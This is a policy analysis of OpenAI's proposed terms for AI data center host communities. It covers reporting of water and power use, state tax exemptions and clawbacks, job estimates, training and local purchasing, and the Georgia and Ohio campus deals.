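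Opponents of mandatory reporting usually argue that it burdens businesses and reveals their secrets. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made data centers disclose their water use to their suppliers, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules before understanding the effect on businesses. OpenAI's support for mandatory reporting weakens that objection, at least for yearly totals. Monthly electricity data could reveal more about how fast a company is adding chips, but a state could publish it after a delay of several months.

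A state also has to decide who must report. On many campuses one company develops the site, another owns it and a third runs the computers. If the law applies only to developers, the duty could lapse when the developer sells the building. The simplest solution is to give the duty to the company that holds the utility accounts, because it receives the water and electricity bills. A campus with its own wells or power plant would also have to install meters and report the readings.

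## Tax incentives, jobs and local suppliers

Most states waive taxes to attract data centers, and under the blueprint they could continue to do so on stricter terms. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI wants these incentives to have public terms, measurable commitments and clawbacks. The blueprint also includes proposals for training residents and buying from local firms. States have long given similar incentives to factories, but a data center spends far more on equipment per employee, so terms that suit a factory can be a bad deal for a state hosting a data center.

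### Why the sales tax exemption gets so large

Forty states subsidize data centers, according to *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). Its publisher, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), is a progressive think tank that wants states to end the subsidies. The most common subsidy is an exemption from sales and use tax, which buyers normally pay on goods they buy in the state or bring in from elsewhere.

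The exemption is worth a lot because equipment makes up most of the cost of an AI data center. Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that tracks business subsidies, estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $360 billion on capital investment in one year, mostly to build US data centers. beSpacific's *Cloudy Data, Costly Deals* reports the group's finding that most such spending goes on building materials and specialized equipment like chips, cables and generators, which at least 36 states exempt.

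Servers also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so the operator uses the exemption repeatedly, whereas a factory might buy its main machines once in 20 years. If servers and networking equipment make up $28 billion of the $40 billion cost of a 1,000 MW campus, and the state's sales tax is 6 percent, the exemption on that equipment saves the operator about $1.7 billion when the campus opens. If the operator then replaces the equipment every five years at the same price, it spends a total of $112 billion over 20 years and saves $6.7 billion.

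Washington State lawmakers ended the tax exemption for data centers' replacement servers, which the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the remaining exemption, which covers server equipment and installation labor for new data centers. He expects that to raise a little more than $25 million a year, as Robinson (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*.

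Local governments can also offer a property tax abatement, which waives part or all of the tax on the land, the building or the equipment for a set number of years. In Ohio, for example, a city can waive up to 100 percent of the tax on a new building for 15 years. Some governments negotiate a fixed annual payment in place of the tax.

### What states lose and local governments gain

The table shows how quickly the cost of the sales tax exemption has grown in four states. The Texas figures come from *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026). The recent Georgia figure comes from a Good Jobs First report that AutoInformed summarizes, and the remaining figures come from Bloomberg Government.

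| State | Earlier annual cost | Recent annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $10 million in 2020 | $2.5 billion projected for fiscal 2026 |
| Virginia | About $100 million in initial projections | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Texas | $5 million to $30 million from 2014 to 2022 | At least $1.3 billion in 2026 |
| Illinois | $10 million when the program began | $370 million four years later |

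State forecasters have greatly underestimated these costs. Georgia raised its projection for fiscal 2026 by 664 percent. About three years ago, the Texas comptroller expected the state's exemption to cost about $180 million in the 2027–28 budget period, and the office now estimates $3.2 billion for the next two years. The main reason is that most exemptions have no cap, so once a legislature exempts a type of purchase, the cost depends on how much companies buy.

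Ending an exemption would raise less than these figures suggest, because some developers would build elsewhere or buy less equipment. Virginia's legislative research agency tried to account for this in 2024 and estimated that the state got back about 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gave up. It judged the exemption's economic benefits moderate compared with those of Virginia's other incentives.

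Local governments can benefit much more. The same agency found that data centers provided from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in five Virginia localities with established data center markets. The highest share was in Loudoun County, which taxes the computers as well as the buildings and has used the money to keep homeowners' tax rates down. This income can be unsteady because computers lose taxable value quickly and the county depends on operators to keep replacing them. In 2021, Loudoun had a budget gap of about $60 million after data center revenue came in below its forecast.

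When a data center replaces its servers, a county that taxes equipment collects more revenue, while a state that exempts the purchase from sales tax forgoes revenue. This partly explains why county boards and state budget committees often disagree about data centers. Counties can also lose revenue if the state's exemption covers local sales taxes. Georgia's localities are projected to lose $1.1 billion this way in 2026. Texas avoids this because its exemption doesn't cover local sales taxes.

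### What the blueprint's conditions would require

Publishing the terms would change practice in many places. States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) reports that 14 states publish no figure for the revenue they lose to these incentives. Since 2015, a national accounting standard has called for state and local governments to report their tax abatements, but *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) describes compliance for data centers as uneven. Illinois became less open as its costs grew. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of projects with an exemption rose from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024, but the state stopped publishing the annual loss in fiscal 2023.

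A useful disclosure would name the parent company, give the incentive's expected value before officials approve it, and report the actual value every year. It should also combine state and local deals for the same site. *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism*, a commentary in Bloomberg Government, proposes this for any company that receives federal tax incentives, so that it can't collect incentives for the same project from several levels of government without the public knowing.

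The largest programs already set measurable obligations, but they require few jobs. To qualify in Texas, a data center generally has to create at least 20 jobs and invest at least $200 million within five years. If each of the 138 data centers that have qualified had to create 20 jobs, the exemption would cost about $470,000 a year per required job. Some larger sites have to create 40 jobs, and many data centers surely employ more than the minimum, so the cost per actual job is lower. Virginia will extend its exemption to 2050 for a company that invests $100 billion and creates 2,500 jobs. If $70 billion of that were spent on exempt equipment, Virginia would give up about $1.5 million per job at its basic tax rate of 5.3 percent.

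An agreement should define what counts as a job, for example a full-time position on the site that lasts at least two years and pays a stated wage, and say whether contractors count. Employers already report wages to state unemployment insurance offices, so the state can check the numbers without relying on the developer. A promise to invest a certain amount is measurable but nearly worthless, because any large AI data center costs billions of dollars to build.

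A clawback clause sets how much the developer must repay if it misses its jobs target. Suppose a state gives a $100 million exemption in return for 100 promised jobs, and the developer creates only 60. A proportional clawback would return $1 million for each missing job, or $40 million in total, but other clauses would return very different amounts.

| Clause | Developer repays | Net cost per actual job |
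|---|---|---|
| No clawback | $0 | $1.67 million |
| Proportional clawback | $40 million | $1 million |
| Full repayment if fewer than 75 jobs appear | $100 million | $0 |
| Full repayment if fewer than 50 jobs appear | $0 | $1.67 million |

Under the proportional clause, the state still pays $60 million for 60 jobs, the original price of $1 million per job, which may be too high. The clause preserves that price only if the exemption is worth a fixed amount. If the developer creates all 100 jobs but buys twice as much equipment as expected, the state loses $200 million in tax revenue and has no claim against the developer. A cap on the total exemption would prevent this, but the recommendation, as EconoTimes describes it, doesn't include one.

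### Why governments seldom get their money back

There appears to be no national count of how often governments use clawbacks against data centers. The best evidence on enforcement comes from Texas, where state auditors had examined only 20 of the 138 qualifying data centers by July 2026 and found six out of compliance (Cobler, 2026, *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*). If the other 118 failed at the same 30 percent rate, about 35 more would be out of compliance without the state knowing. That rate may not hold for the rest, because the sample is small and auditors may have started with the most doubtful cases.

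Texas has a strong clawback on paper. A company that loses its registration owes the tax on its earlier exempt purchases, with interest. But the state can't enforce this against a company it hasn't audited, and few legislatures think to fund audit staff when they create an exemption.

Officials may also be reluctant to enforce the terms. A governor who announced a project rarely wants to admit that it failed, and a company that falls short of its target can offer a new promise in exchange for more time. If the developer set up a separate company for the project, that company may have no money left to make repayments. A state could require collateral, as utilities do to cover unpaid electricity charges.

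Governments usually take less risk if they pay incentives after the jobs exist. In 2017, Wisconsin offered the electronics manufacturer Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a factory in Mount Pleasant that would employ as many as 13,000 people. The credits depended on meeting hiring and investment targets each year. Foxconn missed them, so the state paid nothing under the original terms, and in 2021 the two agreed to a new deal worth up to $80 million. Local governments did worse because they had already borrowed heavily to buy land and build roads and water lines, although Foxconn had guaranteed them a minimum level of property tax. Microsoft later bought much of the land for data centers.

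A sales tax exemption saves the company money as soon as it buys the servers, before the state can check whether it has created the promised jobs. A state could instead collect the tax and refund it each year after checking the jobs. Developers would dislike this because it ties up their cash, but the state wouldn't have to sue to recover the money if the jobs fell short.

### Whether to keep the incentives

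OpenAI's proposal would leave the incentives in place, and there are decent arguments for that. Tax economists generally think a sales tax should fall on household consumption, not on what businesses use to produce things, because otherwise the tax builds up at each stage of production and is hidden in prices. Most states already exempt factory machinery for this reason. But the argument supports exempting every company's computers, including those of a hospital or a small accounting firm, while most data center laws favor only very large buyers.

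Supporters also argue that developers would go elsewhere without the exemptions. Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reported for TechRadar that repeals could raise costs by upwards of 7 percent. For the $40 billion campus, a 6 percent tax on the equipment adds 4.2 percent to the cost, and a combined state and local rate of 10 percent would add 7 percent. That is a lot of money, but many developers care more about power and speed. A company that can connect a year earlier in a state with no exemption may well accept the tax.

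State reviews differ on how many data centers an exemption attracts. Virginia's research agency estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to the state without it. A more recent review for Georgia's state auditors estimated that about 70 percent would have come anyway. Such estimates depend heavily on judgment, and Virginia's predates the current power shortage. Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) mentions signs that substantial construction would go ahead without tax breaks. An exemption may also attract a campus that would otherwise have been built in a neighboring state, in which case the country as a whole gains little.

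A state can therefore end its incentives more easily when others do so too, and in 2026 many tried. Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026) reports that 28 of the 38 states with incentives considered cutting or ending them. CBPP, which counts somewhat differently, found bills in at least 25 states and new laws in eight. In the table below, the entries on Maine, Oregon, Alabama and the governors' pauses come from CBPP; Pennsylvania's comes from Corbley (2026), *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them*; Arizona's from Priest (2026), *Data centers dominated 2026 session*; and Virginia's from Taylor (2026), *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*.

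| State | What it did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Maine | Repealed all its data center subsidies |
| Pennsylvania | Legislature passed a repeal of its five-year-old tax breaks |
| Arizona | Froze its sales tax exemption through 2029 |
| Illinois, Massachusetts, Ohio | Governors paused their programs |
| Oregon | Paused its subsidies for further study |
| Alabama | Tightened the time limits |
| Virginia | Kept its exemption and began to tax data centers' electricity use |

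Texas may repeal its exemption next. Joan Huffman, who chairs the state Senate's finance committee, called the new cost figures "unsustainable" and told Cobler and Mahajan that she might file a bill to do so. The legislature meets in January 2027.

Repealing data center tax breaks would deprive a state of a bargaining tool. A legislature may hesitate to order every data center to train apprentices or publish its water use, but it can make either a condition of a tax break that companies can decline. This is probably the best argument for OpenAI's approach, and it holds only if the conditions are worth the lost tax revenue. A state with many campuses and little spare power has no obvious reason to subsidize more, while a rural state without any might reasonably offer a capped incentive, ideally paid after the jobs appear.

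### How many people a campus employs

A data center provides construction jobs for a few years, permanent jobs on site, and indirect jobs at suppliers and the shops where workers spend their wages. Developers often add the three together, though residents may care mostly about the permanent jobs.

An independent count by Virginia's research agency found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction, which usually lasts 12 to 18 months. Once open, it has about 50 full-time workers, about half of whom work for contractors. If such a building draws 50 MW, it has about one permanent job per megawatt. AI data centers use more power in the same space, so they probably have fewer jobs per megawatt.

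Related Digital promised 2,500 construction jobs and about 450 permanent ones at its 1,400 MW campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan, or about one permanent job for every 3 MW. Developers have a strong incentive to make such numbers look large. Bloomberg Government's *States Begin to Rethink Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) also reports that AI data centers create a small fraction of the permanent jobs that factories do.

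OpenAI used a much higher jobs figure in its earlier campaign for faster building. In its November infrastructure blueprint for the US, OpenAI (2024) promised "tens of thousands of skilled-trade and other jobs" from more investment in AI. That year it also estimated that one 5,000 MW site would create or support about 40,000 jobs, or eight per megawatt. At Saline's rate, a site of that size would have about 1,600 permanent jobs, 4 percent of OpenAI's estimate.

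The other 96 percent would have to be construction and indirect jobs. "Created or supported" is the phrase usually used for the results of an input-output model. Such a model starts with a project's planned spending, uses data on how industries buy from each other to estimate the jobs at suppliers, then adds jobs that depend on workers' household spending. These models are standard, but an economist can get a wide range of answers from them.

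Estimates of job creation depend heavily on whether they count jobs or job-years. If 3,000 people build a campus for four years, that is 3,000 jobs or 12,000 job-years, and the second number can easily be reported as jobs in a press release. Modelers also have to estimate how much of the money leaves the area. Chips account for a large part of the cost, and most of the advanced ones come from Taiwan. A basic input-output model also assumes that the workers would otherwise have been idle, which is unlikely for electricians in 2026. If a campus hires them away from hospital and housing projects, the estimate counts some existing jobs as new.

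The 40,000 figure could still be right as an estimate of all work connected to such a site over several years, but a county can't rely on it as a forecast of local employment. OpenAI now promises to publish expected jobs for each campus, and those numbers will be more useful if it lists construction, permanent and indirect jobs separately.

### Whether equipment upgrades sustain employment

OpenAI's November blueprint argues instead that regular hardware upgrades create lasting demand for skilled workers and local suppliers. This is partly true, and a rough calculation shows how large the effect might be.

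A 1,000 MW campus has about 6,700 racks of servers if each rack uses 150 kilowatts, including its cooling. If it takes 100 hours to remove an old rack and install, connect and test a new one, replacing all of them takes 670,000 hours, or 335 years of full-time work. Spread over five years, that is 67 steady jobs. If new chips need different cooling pipes and power equipment, the work might take five times as many hours and support 335 jobs. Either number would add noticeably to a staff of a few hundred but would not change the economy of a large county.

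Some of these workers would also be specialists who travel from site to site for the manufacturer. Local electricians and pipefitters would benefit most if the operator upgraded one building at a time, because that would give them year-round work.

The same upgrades make the sales tax exemption expensive. In a state with a 6 percent sales tax, exempting $28 billion of replacement servers would cost about $1.7 billion in revenue, or $5 million for each of the 335 person-years of work. Even if the upgrades required five times as much work, the state would lose $1 million per person-year. The upgrades therefore weaken the case for exempting replacement equipment, even though the work they bring adds to the case for hosting a campus.

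### Training residents before the hiring starts

The training proposal is meant to help local people get more of the work. An employer would forecast how many electricians, pipefitters, technicians and other workers it needs each quarter, and share the forecast with building trades unions and community colleges. The unions and colleges could then decide how many apprentices or students to admit. OpenAI's summary of its promises on hiring and training, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026), includes no minimum number of local hires or apprentices.

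OpenAI would itself benefit from more trained workers. In October 2025 it told the White House that its projects would need tens of thousands of new tradespeople, enough to strain the country's skilled workforce, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Says US Needs an Army of Construction Workers, Electricians* (2025).

An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, while a data center building can go up in 18 months. Apprentices do paid work from the start, so a resident could begin on the first building, but would finish training long after it opened. A forecast for one building is therefore of little help to a union. A regional forecast covering five to ten years would be much more useful, but it would have to combine several developers' plans, which companies tend to treat as confidential. Community colleges can train technicians to maintain servers or cooling systems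 in one or two years, which fits the construction schedule better. But a campus may hire only a few dozen of these technicians in a typical year, so colleges should teach skills that other employers want too.

There is good evidence that training linked to a particular industry can raise earnings. In randomized trials of programs that screened applicants, taught skills local employers needed and supported trainees, earnings generally rose by more than a tenth, and in the best cases by about a third. These programs were unusually well run and mostly trained people for jobs in fields such as IT support and health care. The evidence on apprenticeships is weaker. Apprentices who finish earn good wages, but fewer than half of US apprentices finish, and those who do may have done well anyway.

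For years San Francisco asked contractors on public construction projects to make a good-faith effort to give half the work to residents, who ended up with about 20 percent of the hours. In 2011 the city replaced this with a binding requirement that began at 20 percent and later rose to 30 percent, and residents' share passed 30 percent within a few years. A construction boom was under way, so the rule may not explain the whole increase. Still, the experience suggests that a modest target with a penalty will do more for local hiring than a forecast and a promise to cooperate. States have to draft such rules carefully because the Constitution limits how far they can favor their own residents.

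A state can also use a large project to win funding for training that outlasts it. In a Harvard Kennedy School commentary comparing Stargate with Amazon's second headquarters, Goetzel argues that the prospect of winning Amazon allowed Virginia to invest in schools, community colleges and housing, which the legislature would not otherwise have approved. The state also funded a new Virginia Tech campus for computer and data science, whose graduates can work for any employer. But Amazon promised 25,000 office jobs, and Virginia offered it $22,000 for each job once it was created. A data center with a few hundred workers gives legislators much less reason to expand a university.

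### Helping local firms win contracts

Local firms could supply concrete, gravel, fencing, electrical work, catering and security, though they are unlikely to supply the servers. They often miss out because they learn about a contract after the general contractor has already lined up its usual suppliers. OpenAI asks developers to share purchasing plans early enough for local companies to compete.

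Suppose a campus needs 200,000 cubic yards of concrete, starting in 18 months. With that notice, a local supplier can order trucks, hire drivers and perhaps borrow for a second mixing plant. If it hears only three months ahead, it can offer just its spare capacity, and the contractor will probably bring in a larger company.

Early notice won't help small suppliers if the contracts are too big for them. A general contractor may put all the electrical work for a building into one package worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and require a performance bond (a guarantee that an insurer will pay if the supplier fails) that no small firm can get. A purchasing plan should list smaller packages, or require the winning bidder to publish its subcontracts. It should also cover maintenance, since a ten-year contract to service chillers may do more for a local business than a few months of construction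 work.

OpenAI addresses these two proposals to developers and employers, so the blueprint alone would not require anyone to follow them. A state could make its tax incentive conditional on a published purchasing plan and hiring forecast, and on an annual report of how much of the work went to local firms and residents. It should not limit the incentive to developers that buy from in-state companies, because a court would probably find that this discriminates against interstate commerce.

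## How the terms work at OpenAI's sites in Georgia and Ohio

OpenAI points to Effingham County, Georgia, and Pike County, Ohio, as examples of what it offers host communities. It announced both projects in the summer of 2026, a few months before the compact and the blueprint. An OpenAI affiliate bought the land in Georgia, while another company will own the buildings in Ohio and rent them to OpenAI.

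### How the Georgia project became public

OpenAI calls its planned 3,200 MW campus near Rincon, Georgia, Project Camellia. Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, brokered the first meeting between OpenAI and the county's industrial development authority on October 30, 2025, according to The Current GA's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026). The authority is an unelected board that recruits employers and can grant property tax breaks. Its chief executive, Brandt Herndon, had a nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI and was talking to the company several times a week in early 2026. But on April 21, according to the local newspaper, he told a town hall that the authority was not actively considering a data center.

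| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | The development authority approves a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI's affiliate |
| July 22 | OpenAI and the county announce the project |
| July 23 | Residents can question the project team at an open house |
| August 13 | Georgia Power postpones its contract with OpenAI after state regulators prepare to object |
| August 26 | The regulators' staff accept the contract with new conditions |
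| August 31 | The authority fixes the tax rate that determines OpenAI's payments |
| November 3 | County commissioners delay a vote on the site plan |
| November 17 | The commissioners approve the site plan |

OpenAI released Herndon from the NDA eight days before the July 21 vote, but hardly anyone heard about the meeting. The authority emailed the agenda to seven people and listed the project under a code name. Three OpenAI delegates attended, but no members of the public. Herndon said the authority's meetings are open, in keeping with state law, and that few people attend any of them.

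OpenAI now promises not to require NDAs, but that promise might not have changed much here. Some officials who knew about the talks, including county commissioner Roger Burdette, had never signed one. They told The Current GA that they kept quiet because they didn't want to scare OpenAI away. A disclosure deadline would have worked better. Under Pima County's 90-day rule, the project would have become public by April 22, the day after the town hall.

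The county didn't have to rezone the land because in January 2025 the commissioners had unanimously approved a table of permitted uses that lists data centers, according to the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI’s Effingham data center moved forward without public input*. Residents have sued, arguing that the county should have held a public hearing before it allowed data centers on industrial land without conditions, and they want a court to declare that part of the zoning invalid, The Current GA (2026) reported. Procedural claims like this one can succeed, as the Prince William County case shows.

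Commissioners delayed the site plan in early November because Burdette wanted clearer assurances about noise and safety, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026). Two weeks later they approved it unanimously and put off a proposed moratorium on data centers until January, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Approves OpenAI Site Plan, Tables Moratorium* (2026). OpenAI still needs more approvals before construction, and opponents have filed a third lawsuit, which alleges racketeering. A moratorium may do little to stop Project Camellia if the approved site plan already gives OpenAI the right to build under the existing rules.

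### Why reports give two prices

The $20 billion figure comes from the memorandum of understanding, which commits OpenAI's affiliate to invest $4 billion and create 80 jobs in each of five phases between 2028 and 2034. The Effingham County Industrial Development Authority's *Effingham County Leaders Announce Landmark OpenAI Data Center Investment* (2026) gives the same totals, $20 billion and 400 jobs. A TechRadar article published the next day, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026), has a higher figure in its headline. That figure doesn't match either document, so $20 billion is better supported.

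Even $20 billion is probably far below the full cost, since a 3,200 MW campus would cost $128 billion at the typical $40 billion per 1,000 MW. The memorandum may leave out most of the chips, or OpenAI may have promised much less than it expects to spend. Which explanation is right matters to the county because OpenAI's local payments depend on the value of the buildings and equipment.

### What Effingham County gives up and gets

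OpenAI will pay half the normal property tax on its buildings and equipment for 15 years, which Herndon expects to bring in about $870 million. The half OpenAI doesn't pay is worth roughly the same amount, or about $2.2 million for each of the 400 promised jobs. The investment and job targets are measurable commitments of the kind the blueprint recommends. Published accounts of the memorandum don't mention a clawback.

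The original memorandum tied OpenAI's payments to the 2026 tax rate. Local governments then proposed cutting that rate for residents, which would have reduced OpenAI's payments too. On August 31 the authority fixed OpenAI's rate at 32 mills, or $32 per $1,000 of assessed value, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Industrial Authority Approves OpenAI Tax Relief, $90M Deal* (2026). Georgia assesses property at 40 percent of its market value, so a campus worth $20 billion would owe about $128 million a year after the discount. The $870 million estimate averages $58 million a year, presumably because the campus opens in phases and its equipment loses value.

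The authority didn't allow residents to comment at that meeting. Raymond Carver, who lives near the site, told the Effingham Herald that the people around it "are being monetized."

The first benefit to homeowners comes from the land sale. The authority had about $350 million in the bank after OpenAI's affiliate bought roughly 1,440 acres, according to The Current GA's *Effingham promises homeowner tax breaks from part of OpenAI windfall* (2026). It plans to transfer up to $90 million to the county and the schools over three years and to waive its own property tax. Together, the proposed tax cuts would save the owner of a $300,000 home $720 a year for at least three years. Some critics want the money spent on the county hospital and other infrastructure instead.

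OpenAI also promised $80 million in community benefits over the life of the project, or $3.2 million a year if spread over the 25 years of the power contract. The memorandum doesn't include the $80 million. A person familiar with the talks told The Current GA that the company had offered $20 million until shortly before the vote. The total includes a $4.8 million grant for free school meals for all 14,000 students in the county, Sataua reports. That is about $343 per student, or $1.90 per school day if the grant has to last one year, so the schools would probably need to combine it with federal meal funding.

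### The review of the Georgia Power contract

The contract lets Georgia Power cut deliveries to the campus by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high, which makes it a flexible connection. Georgia Power (2026) also announced that OpenAI would pay the full cost of its service and provide financial assurances. These terms match the blueprint closely, but Georgia Power redacted the whole contract, so the public doesn't know how many hours of cuts it allows or how much collateral OpenAI has to provide.

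Under rules that the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) adopted in January 2025, its staff have 30 days to review any contract with a customer of 100 MW or more. They can object if the terms don't protect existing customers from the cost of serving the new one. Staff had never objected to a contract under these rules when NRDC (2026) and other advocacy groups asked them to object to OpenAI's unless it fully protected existing customers from those costs.

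At a commission meeting on August 13, the PSC's director of utilities, Tom Bond, said that staff would object unless Georgia Power agreed to changes. The commission's two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, were already pressing the issue. Johnson, whose district includes Effingham County, said that such a large customer should expect equally close scrutiny. Hubbard had questioned whether the contract's financial protections were sufficient, and he asked the Republican-led commission to object, according to Skibell (2026), in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*. Later that day Georgia Power agreed to change the filing date from July 15 to July 27, which moved the deadline to August 26. This was a shorter delay than the 30 days a formal objection would have added.

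OpenAI responded that it was committed to paying the project's energy and infrastructure costs and would work with the commission (Kann, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center*).

Staff and Georgia Power reached an agreement about an hour before the new deadline. AJC's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026) and The Current GA's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power’s massive contract with OpenAI* (2026) describe its main terms:

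- If a data center ends its contract early, Georgia Power won't recover the lost revenue from households or most businesses.
- The utility will tell the PSC within 15 days when a large data center cancels.
- It will publish a summary of each large contract and report twice a year on its data center customers.
- It will put at least $15 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical household's bill from 2029 through 2031, up from an earlier promise of $8.50.

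The first term could be valuable because it makes Georgia Power's shareholders bear the risk that a campus leaves early. But it doesn't clearly cover a campus that stays and costs more to serve than it pays. Liz Coyle of Georgia Watch, a consumer group, said the agreement was full of "ifs" that could let the utility shift costs to other customers in future rate cases.

The $15 is harder to evaluate. In the letter to the Georgia Public Service Commission, Georgia Power agreed to assume a minimum amount of revenue from large customers when it calculates everyone else's rates. If data centers pay less than this minimum in those three years, the utility should have to absorb the difference. But a household's bill can still go up if fuel, storm repairs or new power plants cost more than expected. The commission will also have to rely on Georgia Power's estimates to judge whether the utility kept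 this promise.

The commission's two Democrats and its Republican chairman, Jason Shaw, supported the result. The commission never voted on the contract, as the Sierra Club and another environmental group pointed out in CleanTechnica's *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract* (2026). The contract is in effect as of December 2026. Democrats will take control of the PSC in January, with three of its five seats, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026). The new majority probably can't rewrite a signed contract, but it can decide in the 2028 rate case which of Georgia Power's costs other customers pay.

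### Pike County and the former uranium plant

The Ohio campus would be more than twice as large. Its site is in and around the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Piketon, where the federal government enriched uranium during the Cold War. SB Energy, an affiliate of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build, own and operate up to 17 data center buildings. OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there for 20 years. Only two of the 17 sites are on the federal reservation, according to WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026), and SB Energy is developing the rest on private land nearby.

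OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, largely from existing power lines. The other nine-tenths of the campus's power will require new transmission lines and power plants, including gas plants. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) describes plans for a very large gas plant and six data center buildings, found in filings with Ohio's environmental regulator. The power plants will connect to the PJM grid, so they could offset much of the campus's effect on the region's capacity prices if they open on time.

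OpenAI says the campus will use about as much water as an office building once SB Energy has filled the closed cooling loops, but that estimate leaves out the power plants. Gas plants with evaporative cooling towers would consume about 38 million gallons a day if they supplied 8,000 MW around the clock. Air-cooled plants would use far less, so residents have good reason to ask which kind SB Energy plans to build.

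OpenAI's assurance on electricity costs depends on SB Energy, which will pay for the grid upgrades and transmission lines. OpenAI will pay nothing until finished capacity is ready to lease. Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and provide credit support for the land, power and buildings needed for the first 4.25 gigawatts. If the project stalls partway, other electricity customers will depend on the collateral the utility holds from SB Energy and on whatever Nvidia has guaranteed.

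OpenAI added $40 million in community grants to an earlier $40 million from SB Energy. It also offers about 844,000 Ohio students $100 each in credits for Codex, its coding tool. The company counts more than $160 million in total benefits, but half of that is Codex credits, most of which will go to students outside Pike County. According to Sataua, OpenAI says local families identified childcare as a priority for its funding.

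OpenAI has promised an Ohio Community Compact that will turn its principles into specific public measures. The county is negotiating a separate document with SB Energy that already includes figures.

### What Pike County is negotiating

Pike County (2026) published a summary of its proposed terms on November 18. SB Energy would make fixed payments in place of property tax on each building for 15 years. It would also make payments in return for sales tax exemptions. At full size, the package would total $3.3 billion to $4.05 billion, but most of it depends on how many buildings SB Energy completes. The table assumes that each building operates for the full 15 years.

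| Buildings completed | Payments in place of property tax | Upfront capital payments | Sales tax guarantee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $120 million | $0 | $0 | $120 million |
| 1 | $201 million | $100 million | $88 million to $132 million | $389 million to $434 million |
| 6 | $607 million | $300 million | $529 million to $794 million | $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion |
| 17 | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion | $3.3 billion to $4.05 billion |

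The $120 million in the first row is the best-protected part because SB Energy would owe it on fixed dates through September 2029, even if no building ever opened. The developer therefore bears the risk of failure, as it does for electricity costs under financial assurance. The sales tax guarantee is the least certain because its conditions depend on the company's talks with the state. The proposal also includes a $6 million fund, unrelated to childcare, that would reimburse local governments for costs the project causes them.

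SB Energy would owe yearly payments for each "operational" building. If OpenAI left and a building stood empty, SB Energy could argue that it owed nothing for that building that year. The final agreement should define "operational" or require payment for every completed building.

None of this is binding yet. About 100 people filled the room when the county commissioners took comments on November 24, and WKKJ reports that residents voiced frustrations, concerns and complaints. They at least saw the main terms before their officials signed anything, while people in Effingham County learned about their project the day after the vote.

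### What "owned and operated" leaves out in Michigan

The compact does not cover Pike County because SB Energy will own and operate the campus, but OpenAI has promised the county a local compact. A community may get little from OpenAI when another company develops the site, as in Saline Township, Michigan.

OpenAI says its partners Oracle and Related Digital, the developer, are arranging the power supply with the utility, DTE. The township's settlement is also with Related Digital. The township clerk voted against accepting the settlement but said she didn't expect the developer to go away. According to Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment website and a weak source for this, she said the township's lawyers had estimated that losing the case would cost each household about $29,000 a year for a decade, which comes to $290 million for every 1,000 households.

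The state gives Saline's residents some protection. In December 2025, Michigan's utility regulators fast-tracked approval of DTE's contracts for the site but attached conditions, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan regulators approve Saline Twp data center request with conditions* (2025). Those conditions apply whether or not OpenAI owns anything in Saline.

The compact may not cover even Effingham County. In its July announcement, OpenAI said that it still had to settle the project's financing and "operating model." If OpenAI sold the campus to an investor and leased it back, or hired another company to run it, the compact would no longer cover the site. Effingham would then have to rely on the Georgia Community Compact that OpenAI promised in the same announcement.

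### What makes a local compact enforceable

A local compact could be a web page or a binding contract, depending on who signs it and what it contains. The table compares a public pledge with three stronger arrangements. The details vary by state.

| Arrangement | Who can usually enforce it | Usual remedy | If the owner sells the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Usually nobody | Bad publicity | The buyer owes nothing |
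| Development agreement | The local government that signed it | Damages, repayment, loss of a tax break or a court order to perform | The buyer is bound if it takes over the agreement, or if state law or a recorded covenant ties it to the land |
| Community benefits agreement | The community groups that signed it | A court order, arbitration or payments set in advance | The buyer is usually bound only if it takes over the agreement |
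| Commission order | The commission, often after a complaint by customers or a consumer advocate | Refusal to let the utility recover costs, refunds or fines | The order still binds the utility |

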